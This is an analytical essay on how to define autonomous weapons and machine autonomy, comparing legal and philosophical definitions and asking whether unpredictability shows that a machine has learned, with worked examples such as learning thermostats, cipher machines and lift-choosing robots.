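The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the laws of war, still wants predictability in the rules. After the conference it called for a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, with restrictions on the rest. This proposal assumes that some autonomous weapons are predictable, because if unpredictability were part of the definition, the ban would cover all of them. In a working paper on the draft report, the ICRC (2026) treated the definition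 as a foundation for the later provisions, and the prohibitions came in separate paragraphs. States could then agree on which weapons they were discussing before agreeing on which to forbid.

The European Union's AI Act (2024), which doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes, separates autonomy from learning after deployment. Under Article 3, an AI system operates with some level of autonomy and "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment", so adaptiveness is optional. The Act's recitals explain autonomy as a degree of independence from human involvement, and adaptiveness as a capacity for self-learning that lets a system change while in use. A *frozen model* is a trained system whose learned values stay fixed in use. For example, a spam filter that learned from a million messages last year and hasn't changed since can have autonomy under the Act without adaptiveness.

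### Taddeo and Blanchard's definition

Taddeo and Blanchard thought that the American and ICRC definitions omitted something important, because neither mentioned a weapon's capacity to adapt. They also rejected the British approach, since no existing or foreseeable machine understands a commander's intent. Their own definition has three main parts:

- The weapon is an artificial agent that can at least change its own internal states to achieve a goal in a changing environment, without another agent's direct intervention.
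- It may also be able to change its own transition rules without such intervention.
- Someone deploys it to exert physical force, and it can identify, select or attack a target for that purpose without another agent's intervention.

A weapon can meet the definition and still be under human control. A commander can decide where to send it and when to recall it, even if it finds its targets without help.

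Taddeo and Blanchard use "internal state" to mean the configuration of the agent at a given moment. For a neural network, a program made of many simple connected units, this includes the learned strengths of the connections. They draw a sharp line between autonomous systems, which can change their internal states without direct intervention, and automatic or automated ones, which cannot. A landmine is automatic because it has no goal and merely reacts to a trigger. Both systems that follow fixed rules and systems that learn can be autonomous.

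The definitions disagree even about quite simple weapons.

| Definition | Pressure-triggered landmine | Missile interceptor with fixed rules | Weapon that learns in use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| UK, 2011 and 2017 | Automated | Automated | Autonomous only if it understands intent |
| NATO | Automated | Automated | Probably autonomous |
| Scharre | Automatic | Automated, if its user can trace it | Autonomous, if its user can't |
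| US, 2023 | Autonomous, on Lundgren and Wood's reading | Autonomous | Autonomous |
| Taddeo and Blanchard | Automatic | Autonomous | Autonomous |

### Does changing an internal state make a machine autonomous?

Lundgren and Wood claim in a note that Taddeo and Blanchard fail to separate automatic from autonomous systems. They give no argument for the claim there, but some landmines support it. These mines contain a timer that disarms them after a set number of days. As the timer runs, the mine changes its own internal state without anyone's intervention. It would be odd to call it autonomous for that reason when the same mine without a timer is automatic.

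Taddeo and Blanchard's best reply is that the agent must change its state in order to achieve a goal in a changing environment. The timer fails this condition because it counts down regardless of what happens around it. An interceptor that keeps revising its estimate of a missile's path does meet it. This seems to deal with the mine, but it depends heavily on what counts as a goal. Someone could say that the learning thermostat has the goal of keeping people comfortable, or that it simply moves a number by half of each correction. The thermostat's classification also depends on what counts as another agent's direct intervention, because its threshold moves only when an occupant turns the dial.

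Lundgren and Wood treat autonomy as a sliding scale. They call a weapon autonomous in the basic sense if it is machine-based and, when working properly, can identify, select and engage targets without human input at the time. Anyone who needs more precision can add a phrase such as "with autonomy of level *n*" and explain what the levels mean. Lundgren and Wood also recommend stating which internal states the system can change on its own, and whether it can modify its programming or goals.

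This is more flexible, but a regulator who wanted a rule to apply only above a certain level would still have to choose the level and explain why it matters. Taddeo and Blanchard at least propose where to draw the line, and borderline cases don't show that they drew it in the wrong place.

### Does a definition prejudge whether people can control a weapon?

Lundgren and Wood's more serious criticism is that it would be unfair to define "autonomous" as implying unpredictability or *run-time learning*, which is learning that continues while a system is in use. They think a definition should leave open whether the things it covers are acceptable. This one would let opponents of autonomous weapons win by definition, because nobody could test such weapons well enough to use them lawfully.

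The legal argument relies on Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions. Article 36, from which the campaign group takes its name, obliges states to determine whether international law would prohibit a new weapon. Article 51 forbids attackers to use weapons that they can't direct at a specific military objective or whose effects they can't limit as the law requires. Lundgren and Wood argue that a weapon which rewrites its own behaviour in the field would violate both. They argue that Taddeo and Blanchard's definition therefore makes a total ban the only reasonable conclusion.

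This criticism of definitions that include unpredictability is persuasive. Under France's 2016 definition, a lethal autonomous weapon was unpredictable by nature, which left little to discuss about whether people could control one. The obvious reply is that some things are hard to control, and an accurate definition may have to include this. Lundgren and Wood accept that the right definition will sometimes influence the debate, but they want people to choose a neutral definition where a reasonable one exists. The American definition suggests that one exists for autonomous weapons.

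The criticism works less well against Taddeo and Blanchard, who wrote that an autonomous weapon "may also" be able to change its transition rules. Their definition can therefore include a weapon that never learns, or one that an engineer can predict perfectly. Lundgren and Wood reply, in effect, that the ability to change internal states would alone make a system illegal to deploy. But an ordinary guided missile changes its internal state whenever it updates its estimate of the target's position, and armed forces have tested and used such missiles for decades.

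Taddeo and Blanchard are partly responsible for the misunderstanding. Later in the same paper, they describe their definition as if it required an agent to have some ability to change its transition rules. They also blame adaptability for unpredictability and for responsibility gaps, cases in which nobody seems fairly answerable for what a machine did. Lundgren and Wood add that some of Taddeo and Blanchard's later criticisms of autonomous weapons assume run-time learning. Even so, the definition as written is more neutral than its critics acknowledge.

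A legal review may be possible even for weapons that learn in use, but timing makes it difficult. A reviewer approves a weapon before anyone uses it, so she can't know what internal state it will have after months of learning, whereas the engineer in the prediction test knows its state at the moment of decision. A weapon could therefore fail a review but still count as automatic under the test, because an engineer who read its latest state could predict every shot. The Pentagon's answer is to test a weapon again after learning changes it, but a weapon that learned continuously would need almost continuous testing.

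A reviewer might instead rely on limits that learning can't change. If the builders of the learning thermostat add a fixed rule against heating a room that has reached 25 degrees, an engineer can guarantee from the design alone that the thermostat will follow it, whatever the occupants teach it. Builders could also confine a weapon to a stretch of sea and a few hours of operation. These limits would help meet the requirement to limit a weapon's effects, but they wouldn't show that the weapon could distinguish a patrol boat from a fishing boat inside that area.

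## What an engineer must know to predict a machine

Whether an engineer can predict a machine depends on what she knows, what she is forecasting, how far ahead she is forecasting it, and how she works it out. The prediction test specifies only what she knows, which is the machine's internal state and its environment.

Suppose the learning thermostat also has the radioactive counter that makes it skip one heating cycle in ten at random. Four people with different information try to predict what the thermostat will do.

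| What the predictor knows | Does it heat now? | Does it heat at 8 p.m. next Friday? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A record of past inputs and actions | A guess from similar evenings | A worse guess if occupants keep turning the dial |
| The design | The odds in a very cold room, a guess in a mild one | A guess, unless she expects extreme cold |
| The design, present state and present input | Nine in ten if the room is below the threshold, otherwise no | Depends on the weather and the occupants |
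| All of this, plus every future input and random draw | Exact | Exact |

Nobody can know in advance what a radioactive source will do, so no real person could be in the bottom row for this machine. A pseudo-random generator is a program that computes a random-looking list of numbers from a starting value. If the builders had used one instead, the starting value would be part of the internal state, like the list on Hadley's cog wheel, and an engineer could predict every skip.

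The engineer in the prediction test has the knowledge listed in the third row, so she can predict the machine's next decision but not the one it will make next Friday. To predict further ahead, she could treat the surroundings as a second machine. The cybernetician von Foerster (2003) connects an organism to its environment so that the output of each is the input of the other. Nothing enters this combined system from outside, so anyone who knows both sets of rules and all the starting values can in principle predict it indefinitely. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) uses the same construction. To apply it to the thermostat, however, the engineer would need a model of the weather and of everyone in the flat.

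Some forecasts are easier than others, even with the same information. The engineer can't predict which cold cycles the thermostat will skip, but she can predict that it will heat in about 90 of 100 cold cycles, and very probably in 84 to 96.

A distant forecast can also be easier than a near one. If the engineer knows only that the threshold is between 15 and 25 degrees, she can't say whether it is above 20 tonight. But if an occupant sets the dial to 22 on each of the next ten evenings, the thermostat will move its threshold halfway to 22 each time. After the tenth evening, the threshold will be within a hundredth of a degree of 22, wherever it started.

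### Trivial and non-trivial machines

Von Foerster calls a machine *trivial* if the same input always produces the same output. A *non-trivial* machine has an internal state that can change, so the same input may produce different outputs at different times. The fixed thermostat is trivial and the learning one is non-trivial. Hadley's automaton, which drinks its tea on every other coin, is also non-trivial, even though it doesn't learn.

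A box with two buttons, two lamps and two internal states is enough to show the difference.

| Internal state | Someone presses A | Someone presses B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Red lamp, then state 2 | Green lamp, still state 1 |
| 2 | Green lamp, then state 1 | Red lamp, still state 2 |

If the machine starts in state 1, pressing A, A, B, A, B, B produces red, green, green, red, red, red. Someone who expects each button to have its own colour will be baffled, because both buttons have produced both colours. The builder, who knows the table and the state, predicts every lamp correctly.

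An engineer who knows the table but not the state can only guess at the first lamp. Once she sees it, she knows the state, because A produces red only in state 1. She will then predict every later lamp correctly without opening the box.

In a 1970 essay, von Foerster wrote that a non-trivial machine's outputs are unpredictable as long as its internal state is unknown, and that its two rules and the sequence of inputs completely determine its behaviour. He later listed unpredictability among the properties of such machines without that condition, which is too strong.

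In *Enigmatic mechanisms in defense of the capability to have new ideas*, Fischer shows that the non-trivial machine has the same structure as Enigma, the German cipher machine of the Second World War. Each key press turned a rotor, so typing the same letter twice could produce two different letters. But a receiver with an identical machine and the same settings could recover the message exactly. Fischer concludes that non-trivial machines don't explain human spontaneity, and the example of Enigma makes it hard to see how a changing internal state alone could explain it.

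Von Foerster also shows that a machine can look random to someone who doesn't know its state. He models an animal in a Y-shaped maze as a machine with eight internal states. In states 1 to 4 it turns left and gets a shock, which moves it to the next state. In states 5 to 8 it turns right and gets food, which leaves its state unchanged. An experimenter who has no idea which state it started in should give it a 4 in 8 chance of turning right on the first trial. On the second trial the chance is 5 in 8, because an animal that started in state 4 is now in state 5. By the fifth trial she can be certain it will turn right.

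Nothing in this animal is random, so the odds describe only what the experimenter knows. It also becomes more predictable as it learns, which counts against treating unpredictability as a sign of learning.

### What an outside observer can miss

Von Foerster liked to tell a story about W. Ross Ashby, a pioneer of cybernetics who worked in his laboratory. Ashby built a small machine with four inputs, four outputs and four internal states, and told some graduate students to work out by morning how it operated. At six o'clock they were still filling in tables. Ashby then told them that there were 10¹²⁶ possibilities.

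That number doesn't follow from von Foerster's own formula, which gives 4¹⁶, or about 4.3 billion. Riegler gives the same figure for a box of this size. The formula counts the ways of assigning an output to each of the 16 combinations of state and input. The machine also needs a next state for each combination, which brings the total to 4³², or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹. Checking them all at a million per second would take about 585,000 years.

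One experiment can rule out many candidates at once, so the number of candidates is less decisive than it sounds. There are 256 trivial machines that replace each of four letters with one of the same four, and four trials are enough to identify any of them. Each output of Ashby's machine might similarly rule out about three quarters of the remaining candidates, in which case 32 informative outputs would be enough. In practice the students would need more, because they couldn't set the machine to the state they wanted to examine.

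A better reason observers fail is that a machine may almost never show the behaviour that matters. A keypad lock with a six-digit code needs only seven internal states, one for each number of correct digits so far, from zero to six. The builder knows which code opens it. An observer who has tried 10,000 of the million possible codes may never have seen it open. She would probably be right to predict that the next code will fail too, but she still wouldn't know how to open the lock.

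If an observer doesn't know how many states a machine might have, they can't determine its rule from any finite record of its behavior. A thermostat with a hidden counter could behave normally for ten years and then start heating only warm rooms. Until then, its record would match an ordinary thermostat's. Riegler cites the more general point that infinitely many explanations fit any set of data. Observers therefore assume that a machine is fairly simple, which works well for most thermostats, but the record alone doesn't justify that assumption.

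### Levels of abstraction

An observer can also fail to predict a machine because she describes it in the wrong terms. Von Foerster recommends a 1945 paper by the neurophysiologist Warren McCulloch about a nervous system of six neurons that prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. No theory that ranks the three options on a single scale of value can predict its choices. Von Foerster concludes that existing theories can't predict them even in principle, but an engineer with the wiring diagram presumably could.

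In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), the philosopher Luciano Floridi and the computer scientist J. W. Sanders made the choice of description part of their definition of an agent. Floridi explains the method in *Levels of Abstraction and the Turing Test*. An *observable* is a variable with a set of possible values and a statement of the feature it stands for. A *level of abstraction* is a finite, non-empty set of observables. To describe a traffic light, a driver in Rome needs one observable with the values red, amber and green. Someone who builds traffic lights would use the light's wavelength instead.

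Choosing too few observables can make an orderly process look random. Floridi imagines people watching a chess game who can see each piece's column but not its row. A rook that moves along its own column seems to stay where it is, and the viewers cannot predict whether a move will capture anything. The game looks almost random to them, although both players are following the rules. If a second group can see only the rows, the two groups can combine their records and recover the whole game.

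Floridi and Sanders count something as an agent if it has three properties:

- It is *interactive* if it responds to a stimulus by changing its state.
- It is *autonomous* if it can change its state without a stimulus.
- It is *adaptable* if it can change the transition rules by which it changes state.

Each property depends on the level of abstraction. A swinging pendulum appears autonomous when the description leaves out gravity and air resistance, because nothing described makes it move. If the observer included gravity as an outside influence, the swing would presumably count as a response to it. Floridi also says that software that learns has all three properties for a user who sees only how it interacts with its environment. For someone who reads the code and sees it following fixed rules, it is no longer adaptable and therefore no longer an agent, though Floridi doesn't say that it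 also stops being autonomous.

The learning thermostat, without the radioactive counter, shows how autonomy can disappear as well.

| Observables | Interactive | Autonomous | Adaptable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Room temperature and heating | Yes | Yes, since one evening it starts heating at 21.5 degrees for no visible reason | Yes, since its rule seems to have changed |
| These and the dial | Yes | No, since it changes only when the temperature or the dial does | Yes, since turning the dial changes when it will heat in future |
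| These, the stored threshold and the rule for moving it | Yes | No | No, since one fixed rule covers everything it does |

This sense of "autonomous" differs from the one in the prediction test, and learning is closer to what Floridi and Sanders call adaptability. But the prediction test similarly depends on the observer, who is less likely to call the machine autonomous when she can see more of it.

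### Is the test relative to the engineer?

As the learning thermostat showed, the test can give two results for one decision unless it specifies which engineer counts.

This kind of relativity isn't always a defect. A wall can be too high for a child to climb but easy for her mother, and both are facts about the wall and the climber. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *Levellism and the Method of Abstraction*, address the worry that their method leads to relativism. One answer is that once an observer has chosen her observables, the machine's behaviour determines what is true of it at that level. Floridi also requires different levels of description to be consistent, so if the driver sees red, the engineer's instrument can't show the wavelength of green.

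Virgo and colleagues similarly argue that interpreting a machine involves both choice and fact. They show how an observer can interpret a machine as having beliefs about its environment. The observer chooses whether to do so, just as she chooses to count a thermostat as "good" if it keeps the room between, say, 19 and 25 degrees. But she can't choose any interpretation she likes, because an interpretation depends on patterns that really are in the machine.

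A relative test is fine for questions about a machine and a particular person. A hospital that buys an infusion pump needs to know whether its nurses, rather than the manufacturer, can predict what the pump will do. NATO's definition of automated systems, which Taddeo and Blanchard quote, requires "a predictable outcome" without specifying who must be able to predict it. Adding that would make the definition clearer and no less objective.

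It is a defect, though, if the result is meant to show something about the machine's past. Whether three evenings of corrections moved the thermostat's threshold does not depend on who is observing it. Yet if the manufacturer lost the drawings and no engineer could predict the thermostat, its decisions would now count as autonomous under the test, even though nothing inside it had changed.

This matters even more for responsibility. Floridi notes that people who buy commercial software can usually run it but not read its code, so the vendor and the customer may describe the same program at different levels. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008) uses the method to ask whether an agent that changes its own programming could become so autonomous that its designer is no longer responsible for it. Whatever the answer, designers shouldn't escape responsibility by keeping their code secret.

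Even if we specify one engineer for everybody, so that the result doesn't depend on who is looking, it still depends on what that engineer knows. An engineer who knows the complete state can predict every deterministic machine whose decision she has time to compute, however much it has learned. An engineer who knows only the design will disagree with her about whether the learning thermostat is predictable.

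### Running a copy or finding a shortcut

An engineer who knows the complete state can build a copy of the machine, give it the same input and see what it does. Sometimes she can also find a shortcut. If an occupant sets the learning thermostat's dial to the same temperature *d* every evening, the threshold after *n* evenings is

*sₙ = d + (s₀ − d)/2ⁿ*

She can use this formula to work out the threshold on the thousandth evening without calculating the other 999.

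Some machines may have no such shortcut. The physicist and computer scientist Stephen Wolfram calls a process *computationally irreducible* if predicting its outcome takes about as much computation as running it. One of his examples, Rule 30, is a row of black and white cells whose colours all follow the same rule. A cell's next colour depends on whether its left neighbour is black, and whether the cell itself or its right neighbour is black. If exactly one of these is true, the cell is black at the next step. Otherwise, it is white. Starting from a single black cell, the middle cell goes black, black, white, black, black, black, white, white, with no obvious pattern. Wolfram suspects that there is no quick way to find its colour after a million steps.

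Irreducibility doesn't prevent prediction. If a machine takes an hour to reach a decision, a copy that runs ten times as fast will reach it in six minutes. But the engineer can't get the answer with much less work than the machine needs.

Running a copy is enough for the prediction test, because it shows that the state and the input determined the result. One could object that this isn't really prediction, since the engineer only watches the same decision happen earlier. That objection matters more when people want an explanation or a guarantee, because a copy gives the result for only one input at a time. A machine that reads ten dials with 100 positions each has 10²⁰ possible inputs, and trying them all at a million runs a second would take over three million years. A safety reviewer would have to reason about the machine's rule instead.

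The copy must also do its arithmetic exactly as the original does, which is surprisingly hard for systems such as language models.

### What the halting problem rules out

People sometimes cite the *halting problem* as proof that nobody can predict what computers will do. The result, which goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936, is that no general method can correctly determine, for every program and input, whether the program will eventually stop.

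The proof starts by supposing that such a method exists as a program called *H*. A programmer could then use *H* to write another program, *D*, which takes the text of any program and runs *H* to predict whether that program would stop if it received its own text as input. *D* then does the opposite, looping forever if *H* predicts that the program would stop, and stopping if *H* predicts that it would run forever. When *D* receives its own text, it does the opposite of what *H* predicts *D* will do. *H* is wrong either way, so there can be no such program.

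Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, extends this to almost everything one might want to know about a program's behaviour. Some programs never turn on the heating above 25 degrees and others do, but no general method can correctly decide, for every program, which kind it is. The same is true of any other property of what programs compute that some programs have and others lack.

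These theorems rule out a single method that works for every program, but an engineer may still be able to prove what a particular program will do. For example, she can easily prove that the fixed thermostat will never heat a room at 25 degrees. Engineers can also write programs in restricted forms that are easier to check.

The theorems also concern predictions with no time limit. An engineer can find out whether a program stops within a thousand steps by running it for a thousand steps.

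The halting problem also assumes unlimited memory, which no real machine has. A machine with 100 bits of memory has 2¹⁰⁰ possible states, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰. If it is deterministic and receives no new input, it must either stop or return to an earlier state within that many steps, and if it returns to an earlier state it will repeat itself forever. Running it for that many steps would therefore show whether it stops, but at a billion steps a second this could take 40 trillion years. Long-range prediction can be impossible in practice even where the halting problem doesn't apply.

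An engineer who knows *s* and *e* can still predict a given machine's next step by applying the two rules once. Predicting a "decision" can be harder because it may take many steps. A chess program allowed to search until it found a forced win might never move, and no general method could tell, for every such program, whether it would ever move. If the program has to move within a minute, she can run a copy for as many steps as the original could take in that minute and see what it chooses.

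Von Foerster compares the students' task with the halting problem, but he admits he shows only that the task would take too long. The two problems are also quite different, because the students didn't know the machine's rule, while the halting problem arises even for someone who can read every line of the program.

### When a small error keeps doubling

Prediction can also fail because the engineer knows the state almost exactly. Suppose a device holds a number *x* between 0 and 1, replaces it at each step with

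*x′ = 4x(1 − x)*

and lights a lamp whenever *x* is above 0.5. If *x* starts at 0.3, it goes to 0.84, then about 0.538, 0.994 and 0.022. There is nothing random about the device, and it doesn't learn.

The engineer measures *x* with an error of 10⁻¹⁰. In a single step, the error can shrink when *x* is near 0.5 and almost quadruple when *x* is near 0 or 1. On average it doubles, so after *n* steps it is roughly 10⁻¹⁰ × 2ⁿ. After 20 steps it is only about 0.0001, and her forecasts of the lamp are nearly always right. After 30 steps it is about 0.1, and after 33 it is about as large as the whole range of *x*, so the forecast is worthless.

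Better instruments help the engineer little because the error doubles at each step. Each extra decimal place gives her about three more steps, so if she could measure *x* to 20 places instead of 10, she would see 66 steps ahead instead of 33. In the learning thermostat with a constant dial, by contrast, each step halved the error, so next week was easier to predict than tonight.

The device isn't computationally irreducible, because a formula gives *x* after any number of steps. If *x* starts at sin²(*θ*), then after *n* steps it is sin²(2ⁿ*θ*). The formula lets her skip the intermediate steps, but it also multiplies any error in *θ* by 2ⁿ, so she still can't predict *x* much beyond 33 steps.

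How much this matters depends on how the device stores *x*. If *x* is a voltage, she will always measure it with some error. If *x* is a number in a computer's memory, she can read every digit, and a copy that rounds the same way will match the device indefinitely. But if the copy rounds differently in the sixteenth decimal place, their values will be unrelated after about 53 steps.

Even with the voltage, her error after one step is at most about 4 × 10⁻¹⁰, so she can predict whether the lamp will be on next unless the next value of *x* is extremely close to 0.5. By the fortieth step, she can say only that the lamp is as likely to be on as off.

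## Whether a failed prediction shows that experience shaped a decision

An engineer's long-range forecasts for the device with the lamp fail, although the device has never learned anything. Someone who accepts that a failed prediction shows that experience shaped a decision could reply that the test applies only to a machine's next decision.

The reasoning behind the claim probably goes like this:

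- A machine's decision depends only on what its builders put in, what it has learned since, and its present environment.
- The engineer knows what the builders put in, and she knows the environment.
- If her prediction fails, the machine must therefore have learned something that she doesn't know about.

A failed prediction doesn't show that experience shaped a decision, because the prediction could have failed by chance. If the machine is deterministic, the engineer in the test could predict even the decisions that experience shaped, because the engineer knows the internal state, which includes whatever the machine has learned.

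### Why the past adds nothing to the present state

One fact *screens off* another when, once you know the first, the second adds nothing to a prediction. For example, a falling barometer is a sign that a storm is coming, but it adds little if you already know the air pressure. The term comes from the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* explains it as a kind of conditional independence.

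Let *h* be a machine's history, meaning everything that has happened to it so far. The argument against the claim about failed predictions is that the internal state *s* and the environment *e* together screen off *h* from the action *a*:

*P(a | s, e, h) = P(a | s, e)*

The learning thermostat's threshold reached 21.75 degrees after corrections of 2, 1 and 0.5 degrees, but a single correction of 3.5 degrees would have had the same effect. An engineer who reads 21.75 predicts that the thermostat will heat a room at 21.5 degrees, and learning which corrections produced the threshold wouldn't change her prediction. If the thermostat also skips one cycle in ten at random, she puts the probability of heating at nine in ten with either history.

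W. Ross Ashby, whose box the graduate students couldn't work out, made essentially this argument in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). He imagined a box with two parts, A and Z, that receive the same input. Part A behaves in a certain way only if the input is now α and Z is in state *y*, and Z is in state *y* only if the previous input was μ. An observer who can see Z predicts the behaviour from the present alone. Another observer, who can't see Z, needs more than the present input, but she can predict the behaviour perfectly if she also takes the previous input into account. She says that the box has a memory, while the observer who can see Z says that it doesn't need one.

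Ashby thought the two observers were describing different systems. In his example, a friend's dog cringes in a corner when a car goes past. A visitor can't explain this until the friend mentions that a car ran the dog over six months earlier. The visitor needs to know about the accident because he can't see how it changed the dog's brain.

Ashby concluded that memory isn't something a system objectively has or lacks. That seems too strong, because the accident left a trace in the dog whether or not the visitor can see it.

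### Does the engineer know everything that matters?

The screening-off argument assumes that past events affect a decision only through traces that still exist. This is hard to deny, because otherwise Monday's correction could change what the thermostat does on Thursday without leaving any mark on the world in between.

Control engineers build this assumption into their definition of a state. *State-space Models* (Frazzoli, 2011) defines a system's state at a given time as the information needed, together with later inputs, to predict its later outputs uniquely. The lecture slides *State Construction* put it more briefly: "The state = the memory." Similarly, *State variables* quotes Sutton and Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, which requires a state to include everything about past interaction that affects the future.

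The state is defined as whatever makes the past redundant, so the past's redundancy is true by definition. But the definition doesn't specify what to measure, and an engineer can easily leave something out. Suppose she wants to predict the motion of a weight bouncing on a spring and knows only its position. When it passes the midpoint, she can't tell whether it is going up or down, so it would help to know where it was a moment ago. Once she includes its velocity in the state, its earlier positions don't improve her prediction.

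*Screening off* can therefore fail when a description of the causes is incomplete, as *Screening-Off and Causal Incompleteness* (2013) points out. Suppose the learning thermostat has a second chip that has learned that the occupants go out on Fridays and lowers the threshold by one degree on those evenings. An engineer who reads only the main threshold of 21.75 will wrongly predict that the thermostat will heat a room at 21 degrees on a Friday evening. Her failed prediction does reveal learning here, but only because she didn't know the full internal state.

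A machine can also keep what it has learned outside itself. *Ashby's notion of memory and the ontology of technical evolution* (2009) argues that a learning machine doesn't need a memory if it can work out from its present environment what it needs to know about the past. For example, a robot might put a chalk cross on every door it finds locked and avoid doors with crosses. Nothing inside the robot changes, but it stops trying locked doors. The equation still holds, because the crosses are part of *e* and the engineer can see them.

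If an engineer knows the machine's complete state, its rules and its environment, and her prediction still fails, either chance affected the outcome or her calculation went wrong. She may have run out of time, made a mistake, or used a copy of the machine that rounds numbers differently. Learning can contribute indirectly, by giving the machine so many stored values that its decisions take longer to compute. But she would have the same trouble with a new machine that had never learned anything if a factory had installed the same values in it.

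### Sufficient states

Roboticists have studied how much of its past a robot needs to keep. A robot could store every action and observation since someone switched it on, but this record would get longer at every step. If the robot has four possible actions and two possible observations, each step can extend the record in eight ways, so after ten steps there are over a billion possible records.

Most robots therefore keep a summary of their history. In *Constructing a derived information transition equation*, LaValle calls a summary *sufficient* if the robot can update it from its present value, the latest action and the next observation, without the full history. He compares this to a sufficient statistic, which summarises data without losing anything relevant to a particular question.

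The learning thermostat's threshold is a sufficient summary of everything the occupants have done to the dial. A cruder summary might record only whether the threshold is above 20 degrees. This summary is the same for thresholds of 21 and 20.2, but if an occupant turns the dial down by one degree, they become 20.5 and 19.7, and only the first is still above 20. The cruder summary isn't sufficient, because the same summary and the same correction can lead to different results.

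LaValle adds that sufficiency is relative to what the summary records. A summary that always reads 0 is sufficient, since its next value is always 0, but an engineer couldn't use it to predict a machine. That requires a summary that also determines what the machine does.

In *A Mathematical Characterization of Minimally Sufficient Robot Brains*, Sakcak, Timperi and colleagues (2023) model a robot brain as a set of information states, a rule for updating the state after each observation, and a policy that assigns an action to every state. They ask how small such a brain can be and still do its job, whether it comes from a learning algorithm, a planning algorithm or human insight. Once the state is given, how the robot reached that state makes no difference to the action.

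In the same model, chance comes from disturbances outside the brain, which affect the robot's sensors, body or surroundings. Once these disturbances are fixed, the brain and its policy are deterministic. If an engineer correctly predicts the command to drive forward but the robot ends up facing a wall, a slipping wheel is a more likely explanation than anything the robot has learned.

Weinstein, Sakcak and LaValle (2022), in *An enactivist-inspired mathematical model of cognition*, show that in a deterministic system, sufficiency is equivalent to predictability. They also measure how insufficient a description is by counting the past steps an observer needs to predict the next observation. Suppose an automaton drinks its tea on every third coin. An observer who saw only that it left the last cup undrunk can't predict what it will do next, but one who saw what it did with the last two cups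 always can, so its degree of insufficiency is 2.

Sometimes no fixed number of past steps is enough to predict what a machine will sense next. One example is a robot on a two-by-two grid that can detect a scent only in the top left corner. Moving left takes it to the scent from the top right corner but not from the bottom right. If it has spent the last hundred steps pushing against the right-hand wall, it will have smelled nothing whichever right-hand corner it is in, so the record of those steps doesn't show its position. An engineer who knows the position can predict what the robot will smell without the record.

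### What history still explains

Some philosophers think history matters more than this. Weinstein and colleagues quote Hutto and Myin's thesis that only an organism's history of active engagement with the world explains how it now tends to interact with the world. On this view, it might seem unreasonable to say that the past adds nothing.

The two positions are compatible if one is about explanation and the other about prediction. The stored threshold of 21.75 degrees is enough to predict that the thermostat will heat at 21.5, but the explanation for that threshold is that an occupant kept turning up the dial. The dog's owner may care more about the accident than about the state of the dog's brain.

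Screening off doesn't prevent the past from being a cause, either. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Suppes' Motivation for the No-screening-off Condition*, Reichenbach and Patrick Suppes held that an event causes a later one if it makes the later one more probable and no *earlier or simultaneous* event screens it off. The barometer's fall doesn't cause the storm, because the earlier drop in pressure screens off the fall. But the thermostat stored its threshold after the occupants' corrections, and the corrections affect the heating through that threshold, so they still count as causes of the heating on Thursday.

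### Four machines

A failed prediction does not necessarily show that experience shaped a decision, because a machine that has learned nothing can also be unpredictable. The table gives an example of each combination of predictability and learning, assuming the prediction is made by an engineer who knows the machine's full state and present environment.

| | Predictable | Unpredictable |
| --- | --- | --- |
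| Has not learned | Fixed thermostat | Robot steered by random numbers |
| Has learned | Frozen spam filter | Learner that explores at random |

The randomly steered robot could be a vacuum cleaner that counts radioactive decays for a second each time it hits a wall, then turns left if the count is odd and right if it is even. Nobody can predict its turns, but it will be no better at cleaning the room after a year. Like the thermostat that skips cycles, it is a counterexample to the claim that a failed prediction shows that experience shaped a decision.

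A predictable decision can still be shaped by experience, as the spam filter shows. Suppose that in training it gave the word "prize" a score of 2.5, "invoice" 1.2 and "meeting" −1.8, and that it blocks any message whose word scores add up to at least 3. It will block a message containing "prize" and "invoice", which scores 3.7, but deliver one that also contains "meeting", which scores 1.9. The builders didn't choose these scores, but anyone who can read them can predict every decision by adding them up.

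*The Necessity of Learning for Agency* (Räz, 2016) describes a learning network in which each input starts a random walk that ends in some output, and rewards change the probabilities of the steps. In one game, an attacker shows an arrow before moving left or right, and the network has to move the same way to block the attacker. It starts with no information about which direction each arrow signals.

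Suppose the learner starts by moving left or right with equal probability, and after training it goes the correct way 19 times out of 20. An engineer who reads its probabilities will predict wrongly half the time before training and one time in 20 afterwards. These wrong predictions come from the random walk, and learning has made them ten times rarer. Von Foerster's animal in the maze also became more predictable as it learned. Räz notes that a deterministic world could emulate the model as well. If the model's random numbers came from a program whose state the engineer could read, the learner would become predictable without learning any less.

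### Comparing machines of the same design

Replacing "internal state" with "design" repairs the claim. On this version, experience shaped a decision if two machines of the same design, in the same present environment, decide differently because their histories differ. Wheeler and Boden similarly said that different histories make agents individual.

Suppose a hospital buys two identical delivery robots that have to choose between two lifts. Each robot keeps a value *v* for the left-hand lift, which starts at 0. After each trip in that lift it receives a reward *r*, which is 1 if the lift came promptly and 0 if it didn't, and changes the value to

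*v′ = v + 0.5(r − v)*

The right-hand lift has a fixed value of 0.5, and each robot picks the lift with the higher value. The staff send both robots to the left-hand lift for their first three trips.

| Trip | Ada's reward | Ada's value | Ben's reward | Ben's value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 1 | 0.625 | 0 | 0.375 |

On the fourth trip the robots choose for themselves, and Ada goes left while Ben goes right. The lift came promptly twice for each robot, but the rule gives more weight to recent trips. An engineer who reads the two values predicts both decisions correctly, so both count as automatic under the original test. Someone who knows only the design and the present environment has to make the same prediction for both robots, so she must be wrong about one.

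A third robot with rewards of 0, 1, 0 and 1 would also end up with a value of 0.625. From then on, given the same inputs, it would behave exactly like Ada. Different histories lead to different later decisions only if they leave the robots in different states.

When machines use chance, the repaired version should compare the probabilities of their choices. Suppose that on one trip in ten, each robot ignores its values and picks a lift at random. Ada will then go left 95% of the time and Ben 5%. One disagreement between them proves little, but running 100 copies of each would make the difference obvious. The random vacuum cleaners will disagree about half the time, even though each has the same odds of turning left whatever its history.

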